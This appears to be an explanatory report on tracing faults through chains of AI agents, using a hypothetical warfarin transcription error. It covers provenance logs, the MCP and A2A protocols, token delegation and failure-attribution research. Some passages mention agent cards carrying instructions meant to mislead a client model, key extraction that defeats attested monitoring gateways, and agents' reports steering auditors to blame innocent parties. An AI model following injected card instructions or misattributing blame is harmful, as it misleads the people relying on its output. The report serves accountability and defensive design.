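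### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A complete record is of limited use if its keeper can change it after a complaint. Company A holds the records most likely to show that its scribe was at fault. Wang and colleagues found no reports that the provenance and monitoring systems compared in the survey used signing or other protection against later changes, so a reader has to trust whoever keeps the log.

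The usual protection begins with a hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from data of any length. Changing "stopped warfarin" to "takes warfarin" gives a completely different hash, and with a sound procedure nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. A log can chain its hashes together. If rᵢ is the i-th record, H the procedure and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then:

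hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Each hash depends on the one before. In a log of 100 records, changing record 40 alters its hash and the 60 that follow. But company A could recompute them all and present a log that looks consistent. The chain shows tampering only if somebody else, perhaps the hospital or a regulator, already holds one of the original hashes from record 40 onward.

An append-only log can store hashes of many users' records. Its operator combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that hash at intervals. Anyone can then check that the log contains a given record without downloading the rest. For a million records, the check takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Similar checks show that a new version of the log only adds to the old one. The public logs of website certificates work this way. Readers still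 need to compare the published hashes with one another, since a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

A digital signature identifies who signed a record. Company A signs the hash of the note with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If company B's system had changed the note, verification would fail. FHIR's Provenance has a field for signatures. C2PA, a standard for images and other digital files, goes further. The AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* notes that C2PA binds signed provenance claims to the file, and contrasts this with unsigned declarations by authors. An AIAST label on its own is an unsigned declaration.

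None of this would have made the warfarin entry true. Company A could sign "takes warfarin" seconds after the scribe wrote it, and every later check would succeed even though the patient had stopped in March. A hash also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, or a change made to a recording before it was first hashed. A clinician or a downstream tool might therefore mistake "verified" beside the entry for a medical judgement. The signature could still be valuable to the patient, because it would show that the false sentence left company A in exactly that form and that no later company introduced it.

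### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Storage is probably the smallest obstacle for a scribe. A 15-minute consultation recorded at 32 kilobits per second, which is adequate for speech, takes up 3.6 megabytes. Audio of all 80 million conversations that Abridge expected to support in 2026 would take up about 288 terabytes. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte a month, storing it would cost under $6,000 a month, before backups and security.

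Agents can use much more space, because each call to a model may repeat everything that came before. If every step adds s bytes and the log stores the full prompt each time, n steps take up:

s · n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 4 kilobytes, a log that repeats all earlier text at every step needs about 20 megabytes for 100 steps, compared with 0.4 megabytes if it stores each new piece once. Hashes also help avoid this repetition, since a later prompt can refer to an earlier text by its hash. Finer records take more resources, and the survey describes tracing single words or passages as the most resource-intensive kind.

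Privacy is a harder problem, because HL7 warns that recorded prompts may contain patient data and need protection. D's prompt might include much of the patient's record, so a full trace creates another copy that someone could steal or misuse. Deleting the consultation's recording soon afterwards protects the patient's privacy, but it also removes the only evidence that the patient said "stopped". A hospital must decide how long to keep the recording, and a patient may not discover the error until a refusal arrives weeks later.

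Entries in an append-only log can't be deleted, but the log can hold hashes while the texts stay in ordinary storage, where staff can delete them. A plain hash of "takes warfarin" would be easy to identify, because anyone could hash the same phrase for every common drug and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the number stays secret and is deleted with the text. Insurers also don't need access to everything. FHIR allows a reference that the reader cannot open, so company E could learn that a recording exists, and hold its hash, without hearing a private conversation.

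Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. A prompt can contain months of work on making a scribe accurate, and HL7 acknowledges that a model card may include information that should not be public. A company could give the hospital a hash of its prompt at the time of each consultation and disclose the prompt itself only to an auditor or a court, who could use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it. This would not help a patient who can't get an auditor or a court to examine the prompt.

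Keeping a tool's name, version and known limits secret is much harder to justify. From January 2025, US rules required certified record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built it, what data it learned from and how well it performed. The government dropped that requirement in October 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in a contract, and a model card would be a natural place for them, but a vendor that would rather withhold them now has one less reason to agree.

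## What agent protocols pass on and what they leave out

Company D's agent has to read the medication list in B's system and then send a request to company E's agent. Each pair of companies could build its own connection for this, but many now use agent protocols, which are published message formats and rules that agents follow to exchange tasks and results or call tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. D's agent could read the list through MCP and send the request through A2A.

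Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. Its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month by July 2026. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and describes live use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Both protocols can carry medical data in any format, including FHIR resources with full provenance, but neither requires provenance.

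### One tool call in MCP

In MCP, a server offers tools and a client calls them on behalf of an AI model. Suppose that B runs a server with a tool called `get_medications`. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), one call works like this:

1. D's client asks B's server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts.
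2. D's model chooses `get_medications`. The client sends that name, the patient's identifier and a request number, along with the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which are compulsory.
3. B's server returns a result with the same request number. It contains "warfarin" as text, structured data or both, and indicates that the request is complete and that no error occurred.

An error here means something like a failed lookup or a badly formed date, so a false entry in B's record still produces a successful result. B can also publish an output schema, which describes the fields that every result will have. B's server must then follow the schema, and D's client should check that it did. The scribe's false entry would have passed this check because it tests only the format.

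Each side should also give its name and software version. Nobody verifies these, and the specification says developers should not rely on them for security. No field identifies the AI model that wrote an entry. The specification recommends but does not require logging tool calls and giving a person the chance to refuse them. D's agent could therefore follow every compulsory rule and leave no record at D that it read the list.

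### Reconstructing events without sessions

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) release of 28 July 2026, calling a remote tool usually began with a session. According to the *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), the server issued a session ID that the client repeated in every later request, which tied the client to one copy of the server. The new release removed sessions and made MCP stateless, meaning that each request contains everything the server needs to process it. Any copy of the server can now answer, so companies can run many copies behind ordinary web infrastructure.

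A single logged request is now easier to interpret because it includes details that used to appear only at the start of a session. If a server has to keep information between calls, it gives the client an explicit identifier, such as a number for a draft insurance request, and the client sends it back as ordinary input. Jones (2026) points out in *MCP Is Growing Up* that both sides can log these identifiers.

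But calls that belong to one piece of work no longer share a session ID. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) argues that no single component can observe all the activity when any request can go to any copy of the server. The loss matters less than it may seem for a chain with several owners, because a session only ever covered one client and one server. D's session with B would never have included E.

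Request numbers are an unreliable way to track a single intended action. A client can reuse a number once it has the response. If the connection breaks before the response arrives, the client must send the request again under a new number, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The number also changes when a server asks for more information partway through a call. A log might therefore show two requests where the staff intended one, and only the other company's records would show whether both took effect.

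W3C Trace Context, a standard way of labelling related requests, is more useful. Several software kits were already putting the label in MCP requests before the July release specified where it goes. The label contains a trace ID that stays the same throughout a piece of work and a second ID for the step that sent the request. Suppose D's agent starts a trace when the hospital asks for approval. Its request to B's server includes both IDs. B's server logs its work under the same trace ID, records D's step as the parent, and passes the trace ID on when it queries a database. Anyone who obtains all the logs can join them into a tree that shows which call led to which.

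The label is optional, and each company still keeps its own logs. A trace also doesn't normally link stored data to the process that wrote it. If company A's scribe wrote the note a week before D's agent read it, the scribe's trace ended when B saved the note, and D's agent started a new trace with a different ID. An investigator could follow that second trace from the refusal only as far back as B's record. B could store the scribe's trace ID in the entry's provenance, but MCP does not require this.

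Investigators will probably encounter logs from both old and new versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for some time. The official TypeScript development kit uses the 2025 version unless a developer chooses otherwise, according to MCP's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. MCP's logging feature is due for removal after at least a year's notice. The maintainers recommend replacing it with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and logs.

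### One delegated task in A2A

D's agent first fetches E's agent card, a file describing E's agent that is kept at a fixed web address. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the card must give the agent's name, version, skills and address, but the name of the organisation that provides the agent is optional.

D's agent then sends a message with an ID, a role and content, which can be text, a file, a link or structured data. The role is supposed to identify the sender, but its only usable values are "user" for the client and "agent" for the server. D's software is therefore the "user", even if no person has read the message. An investigator would have to get D's identity from the credentials or the logs.

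E's agent can answer a simple message directly. For longer work it creates a task, with an ID that E's side generates. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, groups the possible states of a task as follows:

| Kind of state | States |
|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working |
| Interrupted | Input required, authorisation required |
| Final | Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected |
| Placeholder | Unspecified |

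Under A2A, if E's agent noticed that the request gave no date for the warfarin entry, it could change the task's state to "input required" and ask D instead of refusing. In the warfarin case, E's agent instead puts its refusal in an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task, and marks the task "completed". "Completed" means only that the agent finished its work. "Rejected" would mean that it declined to review the request at all.

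The record of the task may have gaps. A2A's specification lets E's agent decide which messages to keep in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some. The specification warns against relying on messages for critical information. If E's agent had asked about warfarin and D's agent had answered wrongly, the exchange might not appear in E's history. D should keep its own copies of the messages, and E should put any condition on an approval in the artifact.

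D also can't reopen a finished task. It can start a new task that refers to the old one, but it has no standard way to state that the first request was wrong or to require E to withdraw the refusal.

A2A messages have no dedicated field for a trace ID. Corti, a healthcare AI company, lists a trace ID as an example of what clients can include in the free-form metadata of its A2A service. Ghumare recommends labelling logs with the task's ID and the ID that groups related tasks. These IDs would help D and E match their records of the refusal, but company A's scribe would have had neither when it wrote the note.

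### Opaque execution

A2A agents work from the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to reveal their plans, memory or tools. The specification calls this opaque execution. D's agent can see only the card and messages of E's agent, the states of the task, and the artifact.

One reason for this design is secrecy. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* states that the design helps preserve data privacy and intellectual property. E's review methods may be a trade secret, and its agent's memory may contain other patients' details. The other reason is modularity, since E can replace its model or add a tool without asking D to change anything, as long as the messages keep the same form. A protocol that exposed agents' plans would also need a common format for them, and developers would have to revise that format whenever agents began to plan differently.

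The same freedom hides changes that an investigator needs to know about. If E replaced its model on Tuesday, its refusals on Monday and Wednesday could look identical from outside. E's agent could also delegate the clinical judgement to another company's agent without the hospital or the patient learning that this company was involved. The refusal alone might not show whether the warfarin entry, a clinical guideline or a fault in E's software caused it.

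The hospital could submit a corrected request to test whether the warfarin entry influenced the refusal. But E's agent might have changed in the meantime, and only E could rerun the original version many times.

Investigators probably lose little when the agent's plan is hidden, because a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable evidence of what influenced it. They lose much more when they can't see what data the agent read and which tools it called. A2A allows E to log this information and give it to a regulator or a court, but doesn't require E to keep such a log.

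Siddique describes a way to prove some of what an agent did without exposing everything. An agent's MCP calls pass through a gateway that runs in a sealed part of a processor, where the machine's operator can't read or alter it. The gateway checks each call against a written policy and produces a signed record, and the processor certifies which code ran. An outsider could then verify that D's agent called B's tool without trusting D's logs.

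Siddique is promoting cMCP, an open-source version of this idea that is still a developer preview. The record covers the gateway but not the tool behind it. Researchers with physical access to the machine have also extracted the certifying keys from fully updated chips, using a device that cost under $1,000.

### What a signed agent card proves

An agent card is a file on a website, so an attacker could publish a copy of E's card with a different address and receive the patient data that clients send. Version 1.0 of A2A defines how to sign a card but does not require it. To sign its card, E puts the contents into a fixed order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same text, and signs the result with its private key. D's software formats the card it receives in the same way and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the address.

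A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed this exact description. It shows who published the card only if D knows whose key it is, because an attacker can sign a false card with their own key. The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a form of identity verification. Ghumare is more careful, writing on the foundation's website that a client should check the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

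The signature does not show whether the refusal was right. E could describe its agent as an expert reviewer of drug requests, and the signature would show only that E had made the claim. It covers the card and not the artifact, so it cannot prove that E's agent wrote the copy of the refusal in the hospital's files. It also does not show that anybody authorised D's agent to send the patient's record. Ghumare warns that the descriptions in a card can contain instructions designed to mislead the client's model, and signing the card does not prevent this.

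### Passing authority along a chain

E's agent needs evidence of what D's agent may do and on whose behalf. This is usually an access token, which an authorisation server issues and a client presents with its requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes tokens optional. Where companies use them, each token is valid for only one server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token to another service. If B's server has to fetch blood test results from a laboratory, it must get a separate token from the laboratory's authorisation server. This rule limits the damage that a dishonest or compromised server can do with the tokens it receives. It can also hide the doctor from the laboratory, because the new token may name only B.

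A token can name both the user and the software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a method for this in 2020 called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. A service exchanges the token it received for a new one that has a `sub` field for the user and an `act` field for whoever is acting on the user's behalf. If B's server exchanged D's token before calling the laboratory, the two tokens would contain:

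| Token for | User | Current actor | Earlier actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's server | Doctor | D's agent | None |
| Laboratory | Doctor | B's server | D's agent |

The second token nests the entry for D's agent inside the entry for B's server, so it preserves the history. But earlier actors are listed for information only, so the laboratory must base its access decision on the doctor and B's server. MCP's authorisation rules do not list this method among the standards they build on.

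The arrangement gets weaker with each hop, especially between organisations. The insurer's authorisation server would have to trust the hospital's and recognise its identifier for the doctor. Members of the IETF have drafted a method for crossing such boundaries, but the organisations still have to agree to trust each other. Any tool in the chain can also start again with its own token, since MCP allows clients to act on their own behalf. Later tokens then identify software and can no longer be traced to a person.

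Permissions can also accumulate. When an MCP server requires an extra permission, the client requests it together with those it requested before, so D's token might include permissions that the doctor granted for an earlier job. Permission labels are often broad too. A label like `files:read`, an example in the MCP specification, could not express a condition such as "file only after the doctor confirms the medication list".

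A2A lets agents send a request back to a person for approval. If E's agent needs a confidential clinic letter, it changes the task's state to "authorisation required" and explains why. If D's agent is working on a task for the hospital, it can put that task into the same state, and the request moves back along the chain until somebody approves or refuses it. Ghumare explains that the credentials should then go to E by a separate route, because every agent in the chain could read them if they were sent back through it. Changing the state does not itself authorise anything, and E's agent must not assume that a credential given for one interruption covers later messages.

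An unbroken chain of tokens would show that the doctor allowed D's agent to file requests, but not that the doctor had read this request.

### What each protocol requires, permits and omits

In the table, "permits" covers optional fields and free-form space, and "omits" means the core protocol has no standard field or procedure. Two companies can always agree to add their own.

| Information | MCP, July 2026 release | A2A, version 1.0 |
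|---|---|---|
| Sender's identity | Permits names, which nobody verifies | Requires a role on each message and an agent's name on its card; permits a signature on the card |
| Authority | Permits tokens, each valid for one server | Permits a card to demand credentials and a task to pause for authorisation |
| Source of data | Permits links and free-form data | Permits free-form metadata and extensions |
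| Uncertainty | Omits | Omits |
| Model version | Omits; permits the version of the client or server software | Omits; requires the agent's version on the card |
| Correction or recall | Permits notice that a data source has changed; omits recall of a tool's result | Omits; permits a new task that refers to the old one |
| Responsible party | Omits | Permits the provider's name; omits who answers for a particular result |

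Free-form space is least useful for expressing uncertainty. An agent can write "possibly takes warfarin" in a message, but the next agent may drop "possibly", as agents dropped conditions in the handoff experiments. Software designed to block requests based on doubtful entries would have no standard field to check.

MCP comes closest to supporting corrections. B could publish the medication list as a resource, which is data that clients can read and subscribe to. If B's staff corrected the warfarin entry, B's server could notify D's client that the list had changed. D would then have to work out which requests had used the old entry and tell E, but A2A has no standard message for such a correction. Without a subscription, D might also use an old copy for a while, because the July release has servers specify how long a client may treat the data as fresh.

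### Work on the gaps

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both MCP and A2A. The July 2026 version of MCP and version 1.0 of A2A are finished specifications, but companies choose whether to adopt them. Standards-track changes to MCP now need a matching test before they become final, which should reduce differences between companies' implementations.

Companies can add missing information without waiting for a new core version, because both protocols allow extensions. An A2A agent can declare an extension as required and return an error to any client that doesn't support it. An insurer could use this to refuse requests that lack provenance. The A2A specification illustrates the feature with a hypothetical extension for citations and source verification.

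Ghumare's list of what A2A still lacks includes a standard registry of agents, shared definitions of their skills, a common way to separate customers who use the same service, and payment. It does not include uncertainty, recall of results or the responsible party, so developers may have other priorities. Ghumare also reports complaints that each layer of a chain produces separate logs.

The IETF work that MCP relies on mostly concerns who is allowed to do what. Several of the standards are final, including the one that ties a token to a particular server, but others are still drafts. The July release of MCP requires authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1, citing its thirteenth draft. It also recommends a new way for a client to identify itself through a web address, citing an early draft. A finished version of MCP therefore depends partly on texts that the IETF could still change.

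The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposes a project and invites comments, so it places no duty on companies A to E.

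## Finding the step where the fault entered

Suppose the patient complains and companies A to E all hand over their logs. Somebody still has to work out which step caused the harm. Researchers call this failure attribution. They try to identify the agent and the step responsible from the record of a failed run. A person could do this by reading the record, but a run can have dozens of steps with pages of text at each, so most of the research tests whether another AI model can do it.

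### The decisive error

Most studies look for the decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have prevented the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a formal version. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i and let the later steps unfold from there. In a failed run, step i passes the test if:

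Z(τᵢ) = 0

More than one step can pass, and by convention the first of them is the decisive error.

In the warfarin case, neither the warning nor the refusal would have occurred if company A's scribe had produced a correct draft, or if the doctor had corrected the draft before signing it. The scribe's error came first, so it is the decisive one. Company E's refusal may not pass the test, since company C's warning alone could have had the same effect.

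Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, instead look for the point of no return, the first action after which an agent can no longer reach its goal. This definition can give a different answer. For example, the scribe's false draft did not make the harm inevitable, because the doctor could still have corrected it.

Many failures have no point of no return, an action after which the goal is out of reach. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed runs by an agent serving simulated airline and shop customers, and found such an action in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, while the goal was still within reach. The share of failures with such an action varied from zero to 87.4 per cent across the agents and tasks they examined. Similarly, if company D's agent had never filed a request, the patient would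 have gone untreated and an investigator would have no wrong entry to point to.

For runs in which the agent gave up, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where it did so, which is usually near the end. On three sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time without using the content of the runs. A high score may therefore simply mean that the labels are easy to guess. Runs can also contain several mistakes. In another benchmark they examined, 81.1 per cent of 143 traces had more than one labelled error, and the average was about four.

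### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark for tracing a failure to an agent and a step. It contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

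*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that named the right agent 72.3 per cent of the time and the right step 52.7 per cent on the same benchmark, ahead of seven other methods the team tested. Newer models explain some of the improvement, but little of the improvement on steps. When the same model read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 62.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 17.9 per cent.

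DeFA builds a graph of the run by linking each step to the earlier steps whose output it used. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where their content came from and what it led to. Finally, a model compares the candidate steps and judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the number of films on both lists as five. The correct number is six, but the agent at step 16 left out *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in the retrieved table. The fault entered at step 16, after the web search and before the error became visible in the final answer.

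A graph of which steps used which outputs does not show whether they used them correctly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore examines the handoffs and classifies each receiving step by whether it introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In the paper's example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. In tests on four sets of failed runs, the graph alone gave mixed results, while examining the handoffs raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

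The gain is small, but companies A to E would argue about exactly this distinction. D's request repeated an error in B's record, whereas the scribe contradicted the recording. Guo and colleagues also found that checking every handoff was often unnecessary. On three sets of runs, checking only the handoffs marked as important in the graph worked at least as well and took 13 to 23 per cent as many checks.

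Deng and colleagues report much higher scores on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro: 85.4 per cent for the agent and 80.3 per cent for the step. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the cause much more certain than a human label does, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7 per cent of the time. The 52.7 per cent score on naturally occurring failures is probably a better guide to what an investigator could expect after a real accident.

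### Replaying a run with one step changed

All these methods rely on a guess about what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Counterfactual replay tests that guess. An investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspect step, substitutes a different action and lets the run continue. If the run now succeeds, the step mattered. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri et al., 2026) uses corrected actions as the substitutes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead has the agent redo the step and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

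A rerun can also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same restart. They run each version five times and calculate:

repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

One study tested 13 recent models on 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop. Each model read the record of a failed run and proposed one replacement action. Because a rerun can succeed by chance, the study also used a placebo, which reran the task from a random step with the original action and succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but every model failed to repair the same five runs. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

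One of their cases shows how precise a diagnosis has to be. An agent handled a customer's claim for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email, and all five reruns then succeeded, compared with one of five under the placebo. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier, which made things worse. All five of its reruns failed, while three of five placebo runs from that step succeeded.

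A successful repair does not prove that the investigator has found where the fault entered. If the doctor had phoned company E to explain that the patient stopped taking warfarin in March, E might have approved the request, but the error would still have begun with the scribe. Canale and Soulis accept that a correction can work without addressing the earliest cause. Even so, agreement about the cause is a poor substitute for testing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models more often than any other model did, but ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

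Replay also requires control of everything after the changed step. Canale and Soulis could restore their shop exactly, because it was a program they had written. To replay the warfarin case from the draft note, the hospital would need the original versions of all the later tools and a way to run them without filing another real request. Company A could replay its scribe alone to see whether it tends to make this mistake, but that would not show what the other tools would have done with a correct note.

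### What a full trace adds

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fuller record helps in tracing a fault. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with complete records that included the prompts and other input each agent received. An AI investigator identified the correct step in 17 per cent of cases with the outputs alone, 30 per cent with the full trace, and 33 per cent with the full trace and replay. It identified the correct agent in 54, 66 and 67 per cent of cases respectively.

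Removing the inputs reduced step accuracy the most, from 30 to 19 per cent, while removing the description of the system and its settings reduced it to 23 per cent. An output shows what an agent did, but not whether it had the right information at the time. Execution under A2A is opaque, so outside investigators work in conditions close to the worst of these.

Chen and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, so current ones would probably score higher. Their investigator also had the correct answer to each task, and without it, accuracy with full traces fell from 30 to 26 per cent. The labels were uncertain too. Before the experts discussed the hard cases, their agreement on which step introduced the fault was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

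### When the investigator has only reports

Separate companies may be unwilling to share full traces. They are more likely to exchange reports of what each noticed and perhaps where it thinks the problem began. Arslan's *Audit Without Verification*, the supply-chain experiment on wording about responsibility, also tested what an investigator can learn from such reports.

Six agents each handled one step in the chain: raw material certification, manufacture, inspection, freight, arrival at a distributor and arrival at a shop. Depending on the condition, one, three or six companies owned the steps. Arslan inserted a defect at one of the first five steps, equally often at each. The defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Every case also had a version without a defect. Across all conditions and repetitions, each of the two models that played the agents,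 GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, received 345,600 requests.

Each agent could see only its own company's information. If it raised an alarm, its report gave the type of problem, a description and a suspected origin, such as "step 2". A different model, Qwen3-30B, acted as auditor and had to name the step where the defect entered. It was given either the agents' reports and the initial paperwork, or the raw documents.

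In 59.5 per cent of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases, no agent had proposed the true origin. The auditor found it in 60.3 per cent of these cases when working from the raw documents, but in only 4.1 per cent when working from the reports. Random guessing among the five possible steps would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The auditor did worse than that with the reports because it mostly chose from the agents' suggestions, all of which were wrong.

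To test whether the suggestions were to blame, Arslan deleted only the line in each report that gave the suspected origin. In the table, a suggestion is right if at least one agent named the true origin.

| Model playing the agents | Agents' suggestion | Auditor right, with the line | Auditor right, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
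| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Deleting the line helped greatly when the suggestion was wrong and did some harm when it was right. The net effect therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong. Arslan expresses this as a weighted sum. If w is the share of cases in which the suggestion is wrong, the change in accuracy for GPT-4.1 Mini, in percentage points, is:

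Δ = 41.2w − 14.7(1 − w)

Arslan does not give a break-even point, but setting Δ to zero produces one:

w = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) ≈ 0.26

By this calculation, deletion improves accuracy if the agents' suggestions are wrong more than about 26 per cent of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the threshold is 25 per cent. Its suggestions were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, so deletion should have made almost no difference overall, and accuracy rose only from 63.2 to 63.5 per cent.

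The break-even point does not carry over to other settings. Arslan repeated the test with a simulated software production line, in which six vendors handled steps such as building, testing and security scanning. Where the suggestions were wrong, deleting them raised accuracy from 6.8 to 54.5 per cent for one model and from 11.5 to 72.6 per cent for the other. Deleting correct suggestions no longer measurably reduced accuracy (the changes were −1.7 and +4.0 points, neither distinguishable from zero), apparently because the remaining record contained enough evidence to find the fault's origin without them.

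The problem remained with more capable auditors. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 read the supply-chain reports, deletion still added 8.5 to 39.0 points if the suggestions were wrong, and subtracted 1.5 to 30.0 points if they were right. A loss of 30 points would put the break-even above 40 per cent, so a hospital would have to measure its own figures. It could insert known errors into a test copy of the chain and count how often each tool was right about the source of an error.

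The auditor also accused innocent parties. Arslan gave it cases with no defect and told it that finding nothing might be the right answer. When every agent stayed silent, it made no accusation in 7,996 cases. When an agent raised a false alarm, it named an innocent party in 34.4 per cent of cases for one model and 62.6 per cent for the other. If company D's agent reported that E's software was at fault, an auditor like this one could easily repeat the claim.

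Agents named the true origin of a defect much less often when it lay with their own company. Arslan concluded that this was because of their position in the chain, not because they were shielding the company. The agent nearest a defect often saw it in the incoming paperwork and blamed an earlier step, even when one company owned the whole chain. Unlike these agents, companies writing their own reports after an accident have money at stake.

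Both settings were simulations, and Arslan added the deletion test after planning the main experiment. But the result has since held up with other auditors and in the second setting, so it is reasonable to act on it. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an auditor can work without the conclusions. The hospital could also reveal the conclusions after the auditor has given its own answer, then look more closely wherever the two disagree.

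### Tracing authors from the text alone

Sometimes neither logs nor reports survive, and an investigator has only a document that several agents wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a signal in the words, which it calls implicit execution tracing.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. Every agent has a secret key that shifts these probabilities slightly in its own pattern. The pattern shows only over a passage, where the agent picks the favoured tokens more often than it would by chance. An auditor with a registry of all the keys scores each stretch of 64 tokens against every agent's pattern and marks a boundary between agents where the best match changes.

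With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Language models dividing the same texts without the signal assigned less than a third correctly. On 100 arithmetic and 100 school mathematics problems, the signal made no clear difference to answer quality.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to attribute the failures. The model named the right agent in at most 4.17 per cent of cases without the signal and in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent with it. The signal helped much less with finding the step, where accuracy stayed below 15 per cent.

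The method works only if every company agrees to mark its output and an auditor holds the keys. Nian and colleagues did not test it against attempts to forge or erase the marks. Two ordinary edits, replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text and translating the document into Chinese and back, each reduced accuracy by five to six points.

In the warfarin case, "takes warfarin" is only a few tokens long, which is probably far too short to carry a readable signal. The signal also identifies who wrote the words, not necessarily who introduced the claim. D's agent would restate the false entry in its own sentences, so the request would carry D's pattern rather than the scribe's. Tracing the claim still requires a provenance graph or something like it.

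### A cause is not yet an answer

Even a perfect method for finding the decisive step would not tell the patient who is responsible, because the definition of that step can contain a judgement about duty. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, taking account of each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent has the job of catching such errors, they attribute the failure to the later agent. In the warfarin case, this rule would attribute the failure to the doctor, who had a duty to check the note, whereas the earliest-correction rule would attribute it to company A's scribe.

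The two rules are based on the same facts in the log but differ on whether failing to catch a mistake should count for more than making it. No experiment can settle that. Chen and colleagues' choice makes sense for a developer deciding what to repair, since a working check would catch other errors too. But using it to assign blame would put the doctor in the moral crumple zone without anyone asking whether the clinic left time to read the note.

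The earliest correctable step can also be one where nobody was at fault. If a door slammed as the patient said "stopped", even the best available scribe might have transcribed the sentence wrongly. The scribe's entry would still be the decisive error, but company A might have done nothing wrong. The method also identifies only a piece of software, which cannot explain itself to a patient or pay compensation. Somebody still has to decide which people or organisations are responsible for it, and in what shares.

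Some of the most likely sources of the fault never appear in a trace. If the hospital bought the scribe without testing how well it recorded medication, a proper test months before the consultation might have prevented the harm. A method that searches the consultation log can't find that mistake, because it happened before the log began.

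## Why companies lock in customers and withhold records

The methods for finding a faulty step depend on companies A to E handing over their logs. Each may have a commercial reason to refuse, just as the makers of health record systems had reasons to keep their software closed.

### Switching costs and silence

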